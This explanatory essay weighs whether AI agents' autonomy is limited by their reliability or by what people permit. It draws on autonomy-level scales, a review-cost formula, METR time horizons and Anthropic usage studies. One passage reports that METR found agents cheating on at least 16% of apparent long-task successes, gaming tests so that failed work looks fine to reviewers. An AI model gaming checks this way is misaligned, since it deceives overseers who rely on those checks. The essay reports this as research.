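# Will AI agents' autonomy be limited by what they can do or by what people will let them do?

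## What are the two views, and what do they mean by autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can act for its user, so somebody has to decide how much it may do without asking. People disagree about what limits this. According to the capability view, agents work under supervision mainly because they still make too many mistakes, and people will gradually stop supervising them as the mistakes become rarer. According to the willingness view, law, liability, distrust and the difficulty of reorganizing work will keep people involved long after agents could work alone.

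Researchers have no standard definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) quotes OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as calling agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which makes independence part of the definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, including one that stops for permission before every step. The broader definition is slightly better for studying how much independence agents get, because it doesn't assume they are independent.

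### An agent that pays invoices

A company that receives a few hundred invoices a month might use an agent to read each one, match it to a purchase order, pick the budget to charge and prepare the bank transfer.

The agent's capability is what it can do when only its own ability limits it. The company could check this by giving it a test account and some old invoices and seeing whether it can take an invoice from inbox to payment at all. Its reliability is how often it does this correctly, including in unusual cases such as a credit note, a supplier with new bank details, or a forged invoice. Its granted autonomy is how far the company lets it act, in practice, without a person's approval or involvement. For example, the company might let it pay invoices under $500 and have the finance manager approve the rest.

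A better model makes the agent more capable and probably more reliable, but it doesn't by itself change the $500 limit. Another firm could run the same model and let it only draft payments, which is why Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, not of a model. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, gives the example of a machine that works alone in a warehouse. It would have the same abilities in a care home, but it wouldn't automatically have permission to work alone there. Similarly, an agent that holds the bank password can send money, but the company still has to decide whether it should currently be free to do so. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) centers its approach on this distinction between access and permission.

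Capability and reliability are easy to confuse because a single success rate seems to cover both. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by asking how an agent behaves when it repeats a task or gets reworded instructions, whether its confidence predicts its failures, and how much damage those failures do. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, record the share of runs *p* that succeed, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Two agents with the same average success rate can therefore have different consistency scores.

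Suppose two invoice agents each get 90% of payments right. The first handles every domestic invoice correctly and gets every foreign one wrong, and a tenth of the invoices are foreign. For each invoice *p* is either 1 or 0, so the consistency score is 1. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each invoice, so *p* is always 0.9 and the score is 0.64. The company can send foreign invoices to a clerk and let the first agent handle the rest unchecked, but it can't safely leave any of the second agent's invoices unchecked.

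Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in overall reliability. In simulated customer service, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The tests covered only two benchmarks and left out deliberate attacks. Regardless of the exact numbers, an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but a bad choice for working alone.

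### Five levels of autonomy

"More" and "less" autonomy are too vague for a detailed argument. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role that remains for the user. The last column below applies this scale to the invoice agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Finds the matching order when the clerk asks |
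| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | Splits the pile with the clerk, who can correct its entries |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but may have no way to take over directly | Works through the pile and asks which budget a doubtful item belongs to |
| L4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Handles everything, but stops for approval above $500 |
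| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | Pays every invoice |

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. To illustrate this, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and take one request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) through all five levels. At L1, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes what the user finds. At L5, the same agent delivers the finished report. A fairly weak agent can also run unattended on a narrow, simple task.

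They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Agency depends heavily on tools. A program that runs sums in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Taking away the invoice agent's bank login reduces its agency, while requiring a sign-off reduces its autonomy.

Existing products support the claim that capability doesn't fix the level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on three families of models, yet their levels ranged from L1 to L5. Chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 or L5. Agents for business workflows often reached L3 to L5 once a company had set them up and switched them on. The ratings are based on public documents and demonstrations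 rather than experiments, so they describe how the products are meant to work.

To measure an agent's autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose starting it on a set of tasks with no human help. If it misses a chosen success rate, a user helps a little, as an approver would, then more, as a consultant would, until the agent passes. The test therefore measures the highest level of autonomy the agent can handle, rather than a level chosen as a design decision. So every deployment has two levels on the same scale, the one the agent can handle and the one people will permit.

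### The lower of two limits

The simplest model that holds both views takes whichever number is smaller:

*granted autonomy = min(C, P)*

Here *C* is the highest level at which the agent does the task reliably enough, and *P* is the highest level the people concerned will allow.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely similar model that ExxonMobil uses to assign levels to its own agents. Reviewers first rate what a system can do, from C1 to C5, and the rating caps the autonomy they may allow, from A1 to A5. (The A-scale is the company's own, though it resembles Feng's.) They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and if it isn't, they choose a lower level. If a system is too risky even for A1, where a person starts every task, they send it back for redesign.

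Two of the company's systems run one level below their cap. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Reviewers rated it C4 but hold it at A3, with a person approving consequential repairs, because a bad repair can corrupt the data that other systems use. Zheng and colleagues say the company won't accept A4 for this system "regardless of the agent's technical capabilities", which makes it a very clear case of *P* below *C*. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but only gives advice, because nobody can undo wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. Both examples come from the company's own account, and it picked them as illustrations, so they show that permission can be the lower limit but not how often it is.

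In these terms the two views become claims that could turn out false.

According to the capability view, *C* is lower than *P* for most of the work agents might do, and where *P* is lower, it soon rises. The view would be false if agents built up good records on a task and their employers knew it, but people still approved each step for years.

According to the willingness view, *P* is much lower than *C* for a large share of valuable work and will remain so as *C* rises. This would be false if employers dropped their approval steps soon after each gain in reliability, including on tasks where a mistake is expensive or leads to a lawsuit.

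Both sides can accept that both limits exist. They disagree about which one binds, on how much of the work, and for how long.

The difference between the views is clearest when a better model arrives and the rules stay the same. Suppose the invoice agent can handle L3 and the company would permit L4. The agent works at L3 because ability is the constraint, and it moves up to L4 when a new model can handle that level. The next model could handle L5, but the agent stays at L4 because the company permits nothing higher. The finance manager still signs the large payments and finds fewer errors in them. If the capability view is right, new models should generally bring fewer approvals, whereas if the willingness view is right, they should bring better work under the same approvals and a growing gap between what agents could do alone and what they actually do alone. Anthropic makes a similar argument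 when it says that autonomy driven purely by capability should jump with each new model, and it calls the gap it infers a "deployment overhang".

Conversely, if a company relaxes its rules and its agents still need constant help, a lack of permission was not what limited their autonomy.

The model is crude. It treats *C* and *P* as separate, which is doubtful when people allow more after seeing fewer errors. It also assumes an agent never gets more autonomy than it can handle, which leaves out over-delegation, where a company can grant more autonomy than the agent's reliability justifies.

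### Whose permission counts

"What people allow" lumps together at least four parties, and they can want different things.

The user works with the agent directly. In the invoice example, the user is the clerk, who can read every entry or approve them all without reading. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a setting closely reflects how much the user is willing to let the agent do. By default the user approves each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically.

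The employer answers for the results, and Zheng and colleagues define the allowed level by how much accountability an organization is willing to take on. Management therefore decides the level, even if the clerk would go further. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) likewise describes delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work, and argues for stricter limits on actions that nobody can reverse. A sensible employer might therefore put the same agent at L5 for matching invoices to orders and at L4 for sending the money.

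The state can overrule both of them. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats European data protection law and the EU's AI Act as hard limits on design, because these laws reserve certain decisions for humans and restrict which data an agent may access.

Third parties are the outsiders an agent deals with, such as the supplier who sent the invoice, the bank, or the owner of a website. They have no obligation to the company's agent. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action when Perplexity's browser agent Comet visited its site without identifying itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching things for a user works just like a human assistant. A third party can enforce a refusal only if it can recognize an agent, and six of the 30 agents in the index present themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser.

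If all four can enforce their wishes, *P* is itself a minimum, the highest level that the most reluctant of them will accept. The agent's developer also affects *P* because it decides which settings exist. Some browser agents, for example, are built to stop before payments.

### Who holds each view

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, bluntly states the capability view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that companies make limited use of AI because the models lack the abilities that most jobs require, above all learning on the job. He calls the alternative explanation, that new technology takes a long time to spread, "cope". Companies hire people all the time, and Patel expects them to take on a truly human-like AI more easily than a new employee, because it could read the firm's files in minutes and a vetted model carries less risk than an unknown applicant.

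Some companies that sell AI have expressed something close to the willingness view. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, called closing that kind of gap the biggest AI story of 2026, according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* attributes a similar message to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Companies that sell AI have a reason to say the problem lies with their customers. Their statements are also about AI use in general, and never thinking to give an agent a task is not quite the same as refusing to let it finish one. OpenAI also expects to help close the gap, whereas the willingness view in its full form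 is that much of the gap will last.

Some people don't clearly belong to either side. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also helped write the reliability study that found agents improving slowly.

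## Why might reliability set the pace?

The capability view starts from the fact that people supervise work that often goes wrong, and that supervision takes time. While an agent makes many mistakes, checking its output saves the company more than it costs. As mistakes become rarer, each check saves less, until the savings no longer cover the reviewer's wages. An employer that watches its costs will then stop checking, even if nobody has become more trusting and no law has changed. On this view, how fast agents improve determines how fast they gain autonomy.

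Most of this argument can be calculated from the error rates and the prices. Only the last step, that employers will drop the check, is a prediction about how people behave.

### Errors over a long task

Suppose a task has 100 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The agent will complete the whole task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will succeed about 90% of the time. Longer tasks fail more often. At 99% per step, the agent will process a five-step invoice correctly 95% of the time, but it will close the month's accounts, which takes 300 steps, correctly only about 5% of the time. An agent that does almost everything right in a short demonstration can therefore fail at most long projects, and a small improvement per step can suddenly make those projects possible.

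Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes do better than this. If an agent repairs half of its wrong steps before they do harm, its effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and it completes 61% of the 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes 90%, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to their greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes. But an agent can only repair an error it can see and undo. An agent that pays a forged invoice gets no error message, whereas a coding agent can run a test, read the failure and try again.

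Errors also cluster in particular tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an agent based on GPT-5 several times on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the same average accuracy per step, clustering raises the overall success rate. An agent that never errs on half of its 100-step tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half averages 99% per step, but it completes 57% of the tasks, compared with 37% if its errors were spread evenly. If the company can tell the two kinds of task apart, it can let the agent do the easy ones unsupervised, as with the domestic invoices in the earlier example.

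### When a check stops paying

Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent gets right, *L* the loss from an error nobody catches, *c* the cost of one review, and *q* the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Without review, errors cost the company (1 − *p*)*L* per task on average. With review, it pays *c* every time and still loses (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*L* on the errors the reviewer misses. Review therefore saves (1 − *p*)*qL*, and it isn't worth its cost when

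*(1 − p)qL < c*, or equivalently *p > 1 − c/(qL)*.

Suppose a review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors. If an uncaught error costs $1,000, review costs more than it saves once the agent gets more than about 99.4% of tasks right, or makes fewer than one error in 160 tasks. If an uncaught error costs $1 million, that threshold rises to about 99.9994%, or one error in 160,000 tasks.

The same formula can explain a spending limit. Suppose the company loses the full amount whenever the agent pays an invoice wrongly. If the agent gets 98.75% of invoices right, the cheapest policy is to check every payment above $500 and none below. So even a company with no reluctance to give the agent autonomy could choose the $500 limit in the invoice example. On the capability view, the limit should rise to $5,000 when a new model makes a tenth as many errors. If it stays at $500 for years after that, something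 other than reliability is keeping it there.

Some of these quantities are hard to estimate. *L* includes whatever the law makes the company pay for its agent's mistakes, and *q* depends on how carefully reviewers check the agent's work. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the company can drop them when the agent is 98.75% reliable instead of 99.4%, even though the agent is no safer, because the company was paying for a check that did little. The formula also counts only the average loss, which is wrong for a company that a single million-dollar error would bankrupt.

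The company also has to estimate *p*. After *n* tasks without an error, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. It needs about 480 error-free tasks to show that an agent errs less than once in 160, which takes a company with 300 invoices a month less than two months. It needs 480,000 to show less than one error in 160,000, which would take the same company 133 years. An agent could therefore be reliable enough for the largest payments long before any single customer could confirm it. Companies could pool their records, but records from an old model only partly apply to a new one.

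The alternative to an unreviewed agent may be a reviewed agent or a person doing the task by hand, and people make mistakes too. Suppose a clerk costs $20 per task and gets one in 200 wrong, while a run of the agent costs $1. The table gives the success rate the agent needs in each case.

| Loss from an uncaught error | Agent with review is cheaper than the clerk | Agent alone is cheaper than the clerk | Review no longer pays |
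|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90.5% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| $1 million | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.9994% |

With the million-dollar loss, the company should still check the agent's work across a wide range of error rates far below the clerk's. It should check the clerk's work too, which is why many companies want two signatures on a large payment. Making fewer mistakes than the person it would replace, as critics of cautious employers sometimes point out an agent already does, is a good reason to use the agent but not, by itself, a reason to stop checking its work.

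### How reliable agents are now

METR's time horizon is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the agent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026. The strongest result belongs to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April, with a horizon of about 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. Both estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 8.5 to 55 hours and 1.6 to 6.7 hours, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has few tasks that long.

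The two horizons don't always grow at the same rate. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% horizon grew from about 4.9 to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon grew only from 49 to 70 minutes. A user who tried both models on a hard project would have noticed a big advance, but a manager deciding which tasks to leave unchecked would have seen a much smaller one.

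Even 80% is far below what the review formula requires. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. As a rough exercise, fitting a METR-type curve to Mythos Preview's two figures and extending it gives a horizon of about two minutes at 99.4%. At 99.9994% it gives a fiftieth of a second, which mainly shows that the curve is useless that far out. The two-minute figure could also be much too low. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the relationship between task length and difficulty for 26 AI systems and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that is very reliable on two-minute tasks may therefore be almost as reliable on half-hour ones.

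The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. On METR's current fit, the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar path. If they do, a two-minute horizon would grow to an hour after five doublings, or about 21 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

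Cheating makes long time horizons harder to measure. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Cheating lowers *q* as well as *p* in the formula, because work that games a test looks fine to a reviewer who relies on that test.

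METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and most have answers that a program can check. Agents do worse on ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents finish 46% of the research tasks that staff delegate to them and that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Success varies widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

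*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. Naam's estimates for real work are 133 times shorter inside OpenAI and 177 times shorter inside Google, or about 12 and 9 minutes. The size of the gap depends heavily on the extrapolation, and some delegated tasks may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses. But even if Naam is wrong by a factor of ten, agents are much less dependable at work than on the benchmark.

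Tasks that call for judgment are harder still. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November by METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents new tests that include longer and more open-ended work. One task was to design an evaluation that METR's researchers could use, and the staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

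Hong (2026) describes a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its index of benchmark scores. An employer who relied on the index to decide how much to delegate could easily have trusted those two models too much.

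None of these figures is near 99.4%. The capability view is therefore right that, for long or varied work where a mistake costs $1,000 or more, even a company with no reluctance to give agents autonomy would still have people check what they do. But the figures are averages over difficult tasks, and an agent can be far more reliable on a narrow, routine one.

### Why people are still in the loop

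If agents aren't reliable enough, we would expect people to still do much of the work alongside them, as they do at Google DeepMind. AI writes most of the company's production code, but the company reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, says AI is taking over some parts of AI research "but humans remain involved", and finds no significant acceleration of the research as a whole.

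This could be evidence for the capability view. Google DeepMind has excellent engineers, cheap access to its own models and a strong incentive to automate, so if its engineers still steer nearly nine in ten changes, the agents presumably need steering.

The willingness view can explain the same number. Engineers may steer out of habit, or because company rules require it. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that people will keep overseeing the process by which AI helps to improve AI (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). A company with that policy would have people involved however good its agents became. The 88% includes both changes that would have failed without an engineer's help and changes that would have worked anyway but received a small adjustment. It would support the capability view if most were of the first kind, and the willingness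 view if most were of the second.

OpenAI's data are somewhat more informative because they relate human involvement to difficulty. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers January to July, agents became more successful over time at the tasks researchers gave them, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. If people intervened because of a blanket rule or a fixed habit, they would do so about as often on easy tasks as on hard ones, so the pattern fits the capability view better. This evidence isn't conclusive, since people may watch hard tasks more closely because more depends on them. Also, an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases.

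People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Better agents wouldn't necessarily change all of that. People make these decisions partly because current models have weak judgment, but a company may also want a person to be accountable for a release even if a model would choose just as well.

### Coding as the best case

Much of this evidence comes from software, where the capability view is strongest. Developers can test a change automatically and restore the previous version if it fails, so *L* is often small. If a bad change costs $100 to find and undo, a $5 review costs more than it saves once the agent is about 94% reliable. If a bad change costs less than $6.25, the review always costs more than it saves, however unreliable the agent is. Review is also expensive when an engineer has to read a large change closely. If each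 review costs $100 and each uncaught error costs $1,000, the company can drop review once the agent is 87.5% reliable.

Agents are producing more work to review, too. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Its researchers couldn't read all of that carefully even if they did nothing else.

Coding agents have also improved unusually fast. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but specifically on verifiable tasks. But a flaw in some software, such as a payment system, can go unnoticed for months and then cost millions.

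METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. So if software companies stop reviewing agents' routine changes, that will be fairly weak evidence of how soon hospitals or banks will do the same, because their errors are harder to detect and reverse. It would be more informative if software companies kept a person on nearly every change long after agents had passed the break-even point, because the capability view would then be failing in the field where it should hold most easily.

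## Do people give agents less freedom than they can handle?

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic examined how much people let agents do and inferred a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them. The study clearly shows that people supervise agents a lot, but it is much weaker evidence that the agents could have managed without the supervision.

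### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic drew on two sources, Claude Code and its public API. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but nearly all the work there is programming. The API, through which other companies build products on Claude, covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link one request to the next. It therefore analyzed about a million separate API tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. Claude did the classifying, and because of privacy rules the researchers could check its work only against internal data.

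Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Experienced users also supervised Claude differently from new users. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. Someone who reviews each command before it runs rarely needs to interrupt. Some of the difference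 may reflect which users kept using Claude. The data cover only accounts opened after September 19, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been permissive from the start.

On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The 73% is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, although some customers may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. If people were simply more reluctant to delegate harder work, we would expect it to rise with complexity. Anthropic suggests it falls because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them.

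### Is it an overhang?

Anthropic's main evidence is that the longest turns grew gradually longer, rather than jumping in length with each new model. Anthropic thinks this suggests that users were slowly learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, and that existing models could already do more than people asked of them.

Smooth growth doesn't prove this. Growth caused entirely by better models could still look gradual, because users take time to discover what a new model can do and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average. Later data are also bumpier. In Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from companies, the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes and then settled near 90. Jellyfish concludes that new models extend how long agents can run, but 90 minutes is within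 the older model's range, so the lasting effect may be small. The newsletter Latent Space also noted a rebound in Anthropic's own curve when Opus 4.6 came out.

Running time is a poor measure of autonomy. Jellyfish Research examined a few of the longest runs and found that one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another was just checking on something every ten minutes. A faster model also finishes its turns sooner without being less independent.

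Anthropic also compares its longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly five hours. It warns that the two numbers measure different things, but still treats them as a sign that people give models less latitude than they can handle. The whole gap could arise because the first number is the agent's working time and the second is how long the task would take a person. According to METR's FAQ, quoted in Every's *The Fallacy of the 16-hour Agent*, agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a task of nearly five hours in about 42 minutes, so the longest turns may already match the hardest tasks the model can do half the time. The median turn is much shorter, but probably in large part because people ask for small things, such as fixing one line of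 code, which takes under a minute however much freedom the agent has.

Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic treats this as evidence of an overhang, but it fits the view that capability limits autonomy at least as well, since people stepped in less as the agent got better. As with the code changes at Google DeepMind, the count doesn't show how many interventions were necessary.

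Missing information and mistakes seem to have ended more turns than the need for permission did. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). When Claude stopped by itself, it usually did so to offer a choice of approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information (21%), and only 11% of the time to get approval or confirmation. However, Claude assigned these reasons itself, and the product's routine permission prompts may not count as stops.

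The user base doubled between January and mid-February, while the longest turns were getting shorter. Anthropic suspects that part of the drop came from newcomers and from people returning to ordinary work after holiday hobby projects. If so, changes in who was using the product, and for what, could also explain part of the earlier rise. Anthropic was also studying its own product, though it published most of these caveats itself.

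### Users have loosened the controls since

By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action and blocks the ones it considers dangerous. In October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users previously had to opt in to giving the agent this freedom and now have to opt out. Part of whatever gap existed in February therefore came from a default that Anthropic could change. The change also removed a manual check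 that many users may have been clicking through without much scrutiny. Auto mode initially stayed optional on enterprise plans so that administrators could review it.

OpenAI's users have also become more willing to give agents long tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analyzed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A classifier estimated the task lengths from a small sample of users, and the figures don't show whether Codex completed the tasks. METR hasn't measured any model that can do tasks of close to eight hours with 80% success, so a quarter of these users were probably asking for more than the agent could do reliably.

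### Who makes the decisions

How long an agent runs doesn't show who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

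The 70% isn't necessarily withheld autonomy, since even a perfect agent would leave it to users to say what they want. People do seem to take plans seriously. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. But the classifier may attribute too many decisions to them, because a decision that looks like the person's in a transcript may have started as the agent's suggestion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial of 50 professional analysts, who 86% of the time chose the option that the researchers had assigned the agent to favor.

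Users who knew more about a task also got more work out of each instruction. Claude typically took about five actions in response to a novice's prompt and about 12 in response to an expert's. Much of this gap comes from differences in their work, but after Anthropic controlled for the kind of task, its value, the model family and other factors, each step up a five-point expertise scale was still associated with 9% more actions.

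Experts may be more willing to give agents autonomy, but they also get better results. Sessions with novices reached a verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. How much autonomy an agent can handle therefore depends partly on who instructs it, and a company could probably raise that level by training its staff, without a better model or looser rules.

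The study left out sessions in which Claude Code runs in an automated pipeline with no person in the conversation. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity, so the averages probably understate how much autonomy Claude Code gets overall.

### What people say they would delegate

Usage data can't easily separate what people won't allow from what agents can't do, but a survey can if it asks people to assume the agent is able to do the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (November 2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person judged one from each area.

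Most people wanted to keep some of the work, even assuming agents could do it. About 15% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none", with the rest spread fairly evenly in between. People were most willing to delegate travel and communication, where 21% and 25% of answers favored complete automation. They were least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32% wanted no automation. They were also less willing than average to delegate workplace tasks, medicine and creative work.

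That reluctance may change. After adjusting for other factors, people who trusted the agent one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted more of it automated. If trust follows reliability, better agents will reduce some of the reluctance. They won't ease people's worry that life would be less fulfilling if an AI did the task, but that worry had only about a sixth of the effect of trust.

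Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the agent should work. The researchers describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Of the usable answers, 66% asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked the agent to do the task itself, with some asking for both. Only 9% explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final say. People may have taken that for granted, but these answers are weak evidence that most of them insist on signing off.

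Most respondents were frequent AI users with a positive view of the technology, so the general public may be more hesitant. Workers seem hesitant too. In a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, cited by Wheeler and colleagues, workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary on nearly half of 844 job tasks.

### What people actually do

People are less careful in practice than their answers suggest. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that what they let an agent do depends on the task's scope, risk and setting, and that they care whether they can undo its actions. But how closely they watched the agent also depended on how much time they had and how tired they were.

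*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) observed behavior directly, giving 73 students 16 tasks in a website's administration system, such as reading posts, creating users and deleting records. Two of the three groups had an AI assistant that could do the tasks for them. If people delegate less when the stakes are higher, the students should have delegated deletions less often than reading tasks, but the study found no significant relationship between the type of task and delegation. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. However, the records weren't real, so a wrong deletion had no consequences for the students, and a study this small could miss a moderate effect.

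The tasks people say they want to delegate also aren't the ones agents are used for most. Travel and communication came top in the survey, but software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. The comparison is imperfect because API customers are mostly building products, not delegating their own errands. Still, agents have spread furthest where their work is easy to test, as we would expect if capability were the limit.

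### How large is the gap?

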